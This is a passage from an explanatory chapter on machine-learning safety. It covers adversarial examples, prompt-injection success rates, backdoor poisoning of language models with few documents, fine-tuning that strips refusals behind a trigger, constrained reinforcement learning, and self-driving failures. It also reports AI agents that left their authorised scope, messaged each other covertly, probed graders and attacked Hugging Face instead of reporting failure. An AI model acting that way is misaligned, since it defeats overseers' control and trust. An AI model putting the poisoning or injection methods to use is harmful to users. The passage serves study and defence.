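More recent papers explain adversarial examples by how networks work internally. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) starts from the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with one another. An attacker could then shift one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones that share its neurons. The paper concludes that this interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*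 (2025) develops the same idea. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit fragile features in the data, while others exploit blind spots specific to one set of weights.

The explanations make different predictions, which is how experiments can tell them apart:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Near-linearity | The network behaves almost linearly between a picture and its adversarial version | *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found the opposite |
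| Fragile features | A network can learn the real categories from adversarial changes alone | It can, to a considerable extent (Ilyas and colleagues) |
| Too few examples | Robust accuracy approaches ordinary accuracy as the data grow | Robustness generalises poorly on CIFAR-10 (Schmidt and colleagues), which fits but doesn't settle the matter |
| Shared neurons | With the same data, a network is less vulnerable if fewer features share neurons | *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports support for a causal role |
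| Blind spots | An attack on one network fails on another, and nothing useful can be learned from it | Such examples exist, but many others do transfer between networks |

Many adversarial examples also fool independently trained networks, which suggests that blind spots are not the only cause. Near-linearity, fragile features and shared neurons could each explain this, so it does little to distinguish between them, and more than one may be right. Ilyas and colleagues say that their results do not rule out other causes, and they mention that an earlier researcher, Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples that do not use fragile features. The cause affects how a developer can fix the problem. If a shortage of data were the only cause, a developer could collect more photographs and train as before, but if fragile features are a cause, ordinary training will produce a vulnerable model however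 many photographs there are.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that neural networks are flexible enough to resist small changes, but wrote that this resistance "must be encoded in the training procedure somehow." Ordinary training doesn't do this. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which minimises the worst-case loss defined above instead of the ordinary loss. At each step, the computer takes a batch of training pictures and searches for the allowed change to each that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. Because this changes the network, the old alterations may no longer be the worst ones, so the computer has to search again for the next batch.

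In the early experiment with handwritten digits, this reduced the error rate under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but the test used the same quick attack as the training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) recounts that many later defences looked good until somebody tried a stronger attack. Researchers now often test with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Even this gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist. Ruling that out takes a mathematical proof (certified robustness).

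The repeated search makes training slower, and robust models may need more data. Tsipras and colleagues asked whether robust models have any other disadvantages. On MNIST, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered digits when there were few training examples, presumably because the altered digits served as additional examples. With more data the advantage disappeared, and eventually the robust models were less accurate than ordinary ones.

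To explain this, they constructed a problem in which the conflict is unavoidable. Suppose the label is +1 or −1. One feature matches the label 95 per cent of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.04 in the direction of the label. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 52 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99 per cent of the time. Ordinary training will rely on this average because it is more accurate than the single strong feature.

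Now let an attacker change each feature by 0.08. The average of the weak features moves from 0.04 to −0.04, and a classifier that relies on it gets more than 99 per cent of cases wrong. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.08 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can do well on both counts. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and a classifier's ordinary error rate is $\alpha$, then

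$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\alpha$$

With $p=0.95$, the limit is $19\alpha$, so a classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy can be right in at most 19 per cent of cases under attack, and one with 96 per cent in at most 76 per cent. More data cannot change this, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows exactly how the data are generated. The paper also proves that, in a version of the problem with a standard linear classifier, minimising the ordinary loss gives accuracy under attack below 1 per cent, whereas minimising the worst-case loss gives 95 per cent accuracy both ordinarily and under attack.

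Here the best-scoring model breaks the requirement, as with the skin network that relied on surgical ink. But the theorem concerns an artificial problem, and people seem able to recognise photographs both accurately and robustly. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and one of them is also perfectly robust, so robustness would not require giving up any accuracy. Ordinary training still finds a fragile one. The theorem shows that a trade-off can exist, but researchers have to measure how large it is on real pictures.

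Bunzel (2026) collected these measurements in *VanillaBench* for 186 models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers tested with AutoAttack. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the most robust model on each of three image collections. The last column gives the best ordinary accuracy Bunzel found for any model.

| Collection | Allowed change | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
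|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 44.8 | 75.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 91.0 |

The newest model on the ranking dates from 2024, so these were still the ranking's best results in July 2026, though researchers may have published better ones elsewhere. The CIFAR-10 figure is clearly better than the 47 per cent that Schmidt and colleagues called the best published result in 2018, even if the two attacks were not identical. But an attacker can still make the best model misclassify about a quarter of the photographs. None of these models would meet a requirement of 90 per cent accuracy on altered pictures, let alone one that no small change ever alters an answer.

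The most accurate models also use better designs, which explains part of the gap between the last two columns. Bunzel therefore compared robust models with ordinarily trained ones of exactly the same design, where published figures existed. On average, the robust models were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The figures for the ordinary models came from other papers and software collections, whose training methods may have differed, so the comparison is approximate. In the wider comparison, which also included closely related designs, only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

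Adversarial training also protects only against the changes that the developer included. A limit of 8/255 on every colour value allows faint alterations across a whole picture. Tape on a stop sign changes a few pixels completely, so it falls outside the limit. Tsipras and colleagues mention rotations and smooth distortions as other changes that could be included, and say that the right set depends on the application. The method also doesn't let a developer specify how much robustness is enough. It minimises the average worst-case loss and accepts whatever ordinary accuracy results. Chamon and Ribeiro instead set a limit on the loss under attack.

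### Prompt injection

Attackers can tamper with a language model's input using ordinary text. The model receives instructions from its developer or user in the same stream of text as the documents, emails and web pages it works on. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material the model will read, hoping the model will follow them. For example, if a lender used a language model to summarise applications, an applicant might hide a sentence in a supporting document telling the model to recommend approval. According to the blog Superalign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that present designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions.

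In an ordinary database program, the programmer can mark which part is a command and which part is a customer's name. A language model has to learn this distinction from examples, and it is often subtle because a user may want the model to follow instructions in a document, such as a recipe or the directions on a form. Text also has no obvious counterpart to the distance $\epsilon$. An injected sentence may be long, polite and visible, so developers cannot simply list all small changes to a text and train against the worst.

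They can still measure how often attacks succeed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases against Opus 5, 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9 per cent against Luna, a smaller version of GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the test to the security firm Gray Swan. It adds that the rate for Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, was 5.5 per cent, and that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a web browser.

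Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can try repeatedly. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, while at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 20 per cent of cases, more than six times as often. Real attackers can often try more than 15 times. If every attempt had the same 3.1 per cent chance, independently of the others, at least one of 15 would succeed in about 38 per cent of cases. The lower measured figure suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others.

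How often attacks succeed also depends on the model's task, its safeguards and the route the attack takes. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports figures from the system card for Opus 4.8. When the model operated a browser, 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat gives a success rate of zero over 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model controlled a graphical desktop, attackers got through in 57.1 per cent of cases by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, few attacks succeeded when they came directly through the chat, but more did when they arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection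 Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

The figures for Opus 5 are a large improvement, but they come from the developer's own report and cover only attacks the testers thought of. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Schneier, a security expert, thinks it is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A rate of 2 per cent may be acceptable for an assistant that drafts emails for a person to check, but not for one that reads messages from strangers all day and can transfer money unsupervised.

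### Planted training data

Poisoning takes place before the system is finished. Developers train large language models on text from the public web, which almost anyone can add to. An attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase, is present. Researchers used to measure such attacks as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models would be hard to poison, because even 0.1 per cent of their data is an enormous amount of text.

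Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each training set and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The planted documents were meant to create a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

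The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity, or unpredictability, of text that the models produced with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 or more means the text is noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked on every size of model with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model needed no more planted documents than the smallest, although it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters.

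The additional clean text did not weaken the attack, probably because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger and so gives the model few examples of what should follow it. Larger models also learn more from each example, as the researchers point out, which may offset any dilution. They found the same pattern with a different backdoor that made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. When they continued training that model on clean text only, the backdoor slowly weakened.

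A developer is unlikely to notice any of this in the standard test. As with the small group of loan applicants, errors in a tiny share of cases hardly affect the average. The attacker chose the trigger and has no reason to reveal it, so practically no test case contains it, and the test error is the same whether the model fails on all triggered inputs or none. Training also favours the backdoor, because the planted documents count towards the average error that training minimises. A model that has learned the backdoor predicts those documents better, so it scores slightly better on the developer's chosen measure than a model without it.

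The experiment has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers do not know whether more complex ones, such as carrying out a harmful action in particular circumstances, would need more documents. Their largest model is small by current standards. They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of the later training developers use to make models helpful and safe, and they describe earlier findings on this question as inconclusive. Even so, the study shows that a low percentage of planted data does not mean a model is safe from backdoors, at least up to 13 billion parameters.

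### Further training that undoes earlier training

Someone who has a model's weights can change its behaviour by training it further, which developers call fine-tuning. Some companies publish their models' weights, and others sell fine-tuning as a service. Most customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as teaching a model the vocabulary of their trade. But if a model learned earlier to refuse dangerous requests, and the new training objective doesn't include refusing, fine-tuning can overwrite that behaviour whenever doing so improves the model's performance on the new examples.

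Souly and colleagues also tested an attack at this stage. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with published weights, on a mixture of harmless examples, refusals and planted examples. Afterwards it complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present, but otherwise still refused them. Without the trigger, it also scored about as well on standard ability tests as a model fine-tuned without the planted examples. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The researchers got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service without access to the weights.

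An attacker can thus remove a safety behaviour and leave the rest of the model as it was. Qi and others (2023, cited by Souly and colleagues) reported that fine-tuning can also compromise a language model's safety when users do not intend it to.

In 2025, Betley and others found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, since a model may answer some questions badly and others as before. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found that it had shifted in similar ways for the training examples and for unrelated test questions. This fits the idea that narrow training changes something the model also uses for other tasks.

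They also varied the training schedule to look for solutions that fit the narrow examples equally well without the wider damage. They found none that clearly behaved better in general. In the language experiment of D'Amour and colleagues, by contrast, models with the same score varied widely in how much they relied on stereotypes. The search for better solutions covered only one narrow task and only changes to the schedule. A developer might do better by adding the wider behaviour to the objective or mixing in examples of it.

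Such damage is tampering only if outsiders cause it deliberately. With or without an attacker, the new objective left out a requirement the model had met before.

### Whether tampering is a learning problem at all

One might object that tampering is a computer security problem. Developers should control who can add to their training data, protect the weights from unauthorised changes, and limit what a language model can do after it has read a stranger's email, just as a lender can ask for payslips to catch false incomes. Additional safeguards reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent, which seems to support this view. Attackers also don't have to keep to the limits that researchers set, so a model that withstands every change to pixel values below 8/255 may still fail when somebody sticks tape on an object.

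This objection is only partly convincing for changes to inputs. A self-driving car has to read signs that anyone can reach, and an assistant that reads email has to read what strangers send. No access control can close these channels without making the system useless. The weakness also comes from learning. Ilyas and colleagues argue that developers should not treat robustness as a goal separate from accuracy, because some of the features that make a model accurate also make it vulnerable. Repairing an ordinary software flaw seldom makes the rest of the program worse, but robust image classifiers are typically several percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. Models themselves can also become more resistant. Without safeguards, the success rate of attacks on Anthropic's browser agents fell from 50.7 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, and to 5.9 per cent for Mythos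 Preview, which was not on sale when VentureBeat reported the figures.

The objection is stronger for weights and training data. An attacker who cannot change the weights cannot fine-tune the safety behaviour away, and a bank that trains only on its own verified records is at little risk from planted documents. But developers of large language models want far more text than anyone can check. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text on Wikipedia. Filtering helps, but it must be very thorough when 250 documents are enough. If an attacker plants 2,500, a filter that catches 90 per cent of them still lets 250 through. Continued training on clean text may weaken a backdoor that gets past the filter, but the developer would have to test the model with a trigger that only the attacker knows to confirm that the backdoor is gone.

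## Unsafe actions by systems that learn to act

A system can do serious harm even if nobody has tampered with it. The risk is greatest for systems that choose actions, such as a driving agent or a language model that can run programs, because their choices take effect without a person having to carry them out.

An unsafe action causes or risks harm beyond an agreed limit. It differs from an error, a malfunction and an accident. An error is a wrong output, and it may put nobody at risk, as when a car mistakes a shadow for a puddle and slows down slightly. In a malfunction, a part fails to do what its specification requires, as when a brake stops working. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that uses machine learning, defines an accident as an unplanned event that causes harm. A car that overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody has acted unsafely without having an accident. If a car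 drives slowly past parked vehicles and hits a child who runs out between them, that is an accident, but the car did nothing unsafe if the risk was within the agreed limit.

Making the parts of a system more reliable doesn't necessarily make the system safe. The chapter borrows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but when it does, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas at high pressure may protect people better, even if the walls are thin. The National Academies similarly define risk by the frequency and severity of harm. Accidents often happen even though every part works as specified, because the parts interact unexpectedly or the designers assumed something false.

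### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from a pedestrian crossing, in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed what the system did in the seconds before the crash. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

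| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
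| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The system detected the woman in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification of her changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not infer that she was steadily crossing the road. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software predicted paths partly from the usual goal of each kind of object and gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still have predicted her path from her speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

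When the system finally predicted a collision, it waited one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid a crash within the braking limits Uber had set. The design did not allow the hardest permitted braking just to make an impact less severe, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. It hit the woman at 39 miles per hour, 5.6 seconds after first detecting her. Within the same limits, it could have stopped from 45 miles per hour in a little over 40 metres, a distance it would cover in about two seconds at that speed.

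The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and its behaviour in the last seconds followed from its design. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. The agency also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. These findings concern design and supervision, so they are not evidence about any training method, but they show that a system can be unsafe while working as its designers intended.

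With the one-second delay, Uber accepted a greater risk of braking too late in return for fewer needless stops. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure makes such trade-offs automatically, using whatever numbers the designer has put into the reward.

### How expected reward trades harm for gain

Suppose a driving agent can choose between two routes. The fast one earns a reward of 10 and has a 0.001 chance of a crash. The slow one earns 8 and has no chance of a crash. If the reward formula leaves out crashes, the agent learns to take the fast route. If the designer subtracts an amount $C$ for each crash, the fast route still has the higher expected reward as long as

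$$10 - 0.001\,C > 8, \quad\text{that is,}\quad C < 2000$$

A penalty of 1,000 per crash lowers the expected reward of the fast route only from 10 to 9, so the agent keeps taking it, even though the penalty is a hundred times the reward for the whole trip.

The designer wanted a limit, for example at most one crash in 10,000 trips, and probably never had an opinion on whether a crash is worth 2,000 units of reward. To enforce the limit through the reward, she has to guess a crash penalty that exceeds the dangerous option's extra reward divided by its extra risk, and she may not know those quantities. If passengers start to value speed more, so that the fast route earns 13, the break-even penalty rises to 5,000, and a penalty of 3,000 no longer keeps the agent off the fast route.

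A very large penalty for crashes causes a different problem. Suppose the slow route has a one in 100,000 chance of a crash, which is well within the designer's limit. With a penalty of one million per crash, the route's expected reward is $8 - 10 = -2$, so the agent does better by never leaving the garage.

Something like this trade-off appeared in Waymo's driverless cars in the autumn of 2025. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and some of Waymo's cars stopped but then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The software had features to keep the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A version released in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would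 do. After that change, some cars waiting for a school bus calculated that they might be blocking it and moved off to clear the way.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to this behaviour. It changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. The filing does not specify whether the original priority came from training or from a hand-written rule. In either case, the software let a reasonable preference for letting a bus pass override a legal requirement, which it should not have been able to do.

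### Limits instead of prices

Designers can also state the limit directly. A reinforcement learning problem usually takes the form of a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the reward, and the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, which measures harm separately from reward, and a limit $c$ on its expected total:

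$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\mathrm{Reward}(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathrm{Cost}(s_t,a_t)\right]\le c$$

Here $a_t$ is the action that the policy chooses in state $s_t$. The agent should collect as much reward as it can, but only with policies that keep the expected cost within the limit. A designer can add several costs, each with its own limit.

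In the route example, let a crash have a cost of 1 and set the limit $c$ to 0.0001, or one crash in 10,000 trips. An agent that always takes the fast route has an expected cost of 0.001, so it exceeds the limit no matter how much reward the route earns. The designer no longer has to guess how large a penalty to give a crash.

The best policy within the limit is to pick the fast route at random on one trip in ten. This has an expected cost of exactly 0.0001 and an average reward of 8.2, compared with 8 for always driving slowly. No fixed penalty on cost singles out this mixture, because below 2,000 the agent does best by always taking the fast route, above 2,000 it does best by always taking the slow one, and at exactly 2,000 every mixture scores the same. But passengers on the fast trips face ten times the agreed risk. If the designer meant the limit to protect every passenger on every trip,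 she has to apply it to each choice of route rather than to the average over trips.

An expected cost can also differ from the chance that anything goes wrong. Suppose the cost counts the seconds that a car spends above the speed limit. One policy speeds for a single second on every trip. Another obeys the limit on 99 trips out of 100 and speeds for 100 seconds on the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of one second per trip, so a limit on expected cost treats them alike. A limit on the probability of any violation has this form:

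$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Cost}(s_t,a_t)>0 \text{ at some step } t\big)\le\delta$$

If $\delta$ is 2 per cent, the first policy fails because it breaks the speed limit on every trip, while the second complies because it does so on only 1 per cent of trips. Complying doesn't make the second policy safer, because a hundred seconds of speeding in a row may be far more dangerous than a hundred separate seconds. The designer has to decide whether the requirement should limit the amount of harm or the chance of any harm.

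The designer can limit the probability of a violation by limiting the expected total cost. If every violation costs at least 1, the probability cannot exceed the expected total cost, so it is enough to set the cost limit $c$ equal to the allowed probability $\delta$. This limit is often much stricter than necessary. If both are 0.02, the policy that speeds on one trip in a hundred meets the probability requirement but far exceeds the cost limit. The method also fails if the designer discounts costs as she does rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation that costs 1 counts for only 0.13 at step 200, so a policy can stay within the cost limit by delaying its violations.

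### Learning by trial, and harms too rare to learn from

A limit on the finished policy doesn't protect anybody while the agent is still learning. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and trying unfamiliar actions is called exploration. If an agent starts with no information about the danger of the fast route, it can find out only by crashing. It may break the limit many times before it learns a safe policy.

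Developers therefore do much of the training in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. This works as long as the simulator includes the relevant dangers and makes them about as likely as they are in reality. Eventually the system has to drive on real roads, usually with a person ready to intervene. The operator in Tempe had that job, and Uber had recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

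The opposite problem is that an agent may never encounter the harm. With a 0.001 chance of a crash per trip, about 61 per cent of agents that took the fast route 500 times would never crash. They would receive a reward of 10 on every trip. Raising the penalty for a crash makes no difference to these agents, because they never receive it. A constraint doesn't help either if the developer estimates the crash rate from the same trips, since an estimate of zero satisfies any limit. The developer needs about 3,000 trips without a crash to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 for a limit of one in 10,000.

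Past crash records would have given little warning of the crash in Tempe. The NTSB found no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years of records for that stretch of road. The city later counted 66 pedestrians there in 24 hours, on a day with a musical event nearby. About 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound lanes. A car could have driven that stretch many times without encountering a pedestrian in the road.

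Developers can stage rare situations on a test track or add them to a simulator, but only if they think of them. In situations they didn't foresee, a system could slow down and keep more distance if it could detect that the situation is unlike anything in its training data. The National Academies recommend this kind of caution for automated cars, but report that it is hard to tell with current methods whether the training data cover a new input well.

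### Agents that act outside their authorised scope

Some language models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks by running programs and searching for information. They are commonly required to stay within their authorised scope, meaning the systems and methods they have permission to use. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the usual safeguards for the tests but intended the agents to have no internet access.

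Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, some even though they had written in their reasoning that it was outside the scope of their task. There was so much text that the investigators relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

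Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The attack grew out of their joint attempts to pass anyway, and METR concluded that its main purpose seemed to be finding out how the automatic scoring worked. This is a case of exploiting a flawed measure of success. OpenAI also points to the impossible tasks in its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Agents with impossible tasks could have stopped and reported failure, but they rarely did.

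OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so fewer than a tenth of them joined the attack. The system would therefore have met a requirement that at least 90 per cent of agents stay within scope. With so many agents, a serious breach can occur even if each agent rarely commits a violation, particularly if they can communicate, because one agent can then pass on what it has found to hundreds of others.

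The evidence about how training contributed is weaker. OpenAI reports that in one training run for the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, for instance by looking for hidden files or the code that graded them. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. OpenAI also believes the unauthorised communication began when models carried over habits from other training tasks that allowed them to work together.

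OpenAI observed the increase during training but inferred its effect on the July attack. Testing that inference would require training a comparable model without rewarding the probing, then repeating the evaluation. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or set out to confirm OpenAI's claims, so the explanation currently rests on the company's own analysis. If that analysis is right, the reward worked much as it did in the route example, encouraging success with too small a penalty, or none, for leaving the authorised scope.

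The incident also shows that exploration itself can break a requirement. Agents first reached the internet during training in May, although OpenAI had not given them access. An internal team noticed this in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

### Whether to compare rates of harm with those of human drivers

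Human operators cause harm too. In 2018, 36,560 people died on US roads, and the NTSB told the Senate that human error caused most of these deaths. One view is that no driver meets every requirement all the time, so an automated system should be judged by whether it causes less harm per mile than the people it replaces.

That comparison is the right one for some decisions. Good Morning America reports Waymo's own claim that its cars have a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, and Government Technology reports that they had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. If Waymo's claim is even roughly correct, banning the cars until they make no mistakes would lead to more injuries.

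A system with a low average rate can still fail in specific situations. In 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had solved the school bus problem, because most of the reported incidents happened after the update was complete. The Straits Times's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing the street. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

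Waymo's cars also drove into motorway lanes that were closed for construction. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) quotes the recall notice, which lists "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" as one cause. As with the school buses, a sensible aim had taken priority over a rule. According to The Straits Times's *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), California barred the cars from its freeways after a series of such incidents, although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. The article also repeats Waymo's claim that its cars do better than comparable human drivers, which could be true despite these incidents.

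Suppose, for example, that human drivers cause 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, 2 of them at stopped school buses, and that a driverless fleet causes 20 over the same distance, 4 of them at stopped school buses. The fleet is five times safer overall but twice as dangerous for children getting off a bus. Encounters with school buses are too rare to affect the overall crash rate much, just as a small group of loan applicants hardly affects a lender's average error.

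A fairer comparison would be with human drivers, who often behave badly around school buses. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Three other vehicles drove past. The car sent a remote human assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth vehicle had passed, the assistant wrongly answered "No". The car then passed the bus, followed by one more vehicle. This preliminary account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Six vehicles broke the law by passing the bus, and five of them were ordinary passenger vehicles.

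The published counts of 12 citations or 19 violations cannot show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers respond better to stopped school buses. That comparison would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars had met, as well as the violation rate for human drivers on the same streets. A bad human driver affects one vehicle, while Waymo estimated that the defect was present in all 3,067 cars it recalled. A correction can also reach every car, and Waymo updated the whole fleet in less than two weeks.

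Even if Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses less often than human drivers do, that would not show that they comply with Texas law, which requires every driver to stay stopped. Waymo did not treat the human rate as decisive either. In December 2025, its safety board reviewed that rate along with other information about the problem and decided to recall the cars.

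## Biased decisions

A lender's model can do well on average and still treat one group of applicants worse than another. People call such a model biased, but the word has an older meaning in statistics: a tendency to miss in one direction. A scale that always reads a kilogram too heavy is biased in this sense, while one whose errors average out to zero is not. Formally, the bias of an estimate $\hat q$ of a quantity $q$ is $\mathbb{E}[\hat q]-q$.

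Here, bias means a difference between groups that a stated criterion forbids. A system can be biased in this sense without any statistical bias. For example, a hospital's forecast of medical costs may be right on average for every group, but using it to decide who needs care may still be unfair to one group.

### Four criteria for one set of loan decisions

Suppose a lender decides 200 loan applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and we know which applicants would repay, including those it refuses. The numbers are invented, and real repayment rates are much higher.

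| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 4 |
| Would not repay, approved | 10 | 4 |
| Would not repay, refused | 40 | 76 |

Let $\hat y=1$ mean that the lender approves the loan, $y=1$ that the applicant would repay it, and $g$ the applicant's group.

**Equal selection rates** means that the lender approves the same share of each group:

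$$\Pr(\hat y=1\mid g=A)=\Pr(\hat y=1\mid g=B)$$

The lender approves 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, so it fails this test. US employment regulators use a looser version, the 80 per cent rule, under which every group's acceptance rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's (Kusner and Loftus, 2020, *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*). Group B's rate is only 40 per cent of group A's, so the lender fails that version too.

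**Equal error rates** means that both kinds of mistake are equally common in each group:

$$\Pr(\hat y=0\mid y=1,\,g=A)=\Pr(\hat y=0\mid y=1,\,g=B)$$
$$\Pr(\hat y=1\mid y=0,\,g=A)=\Pr(\hat y=1\mid y=0,\,g=B)$$

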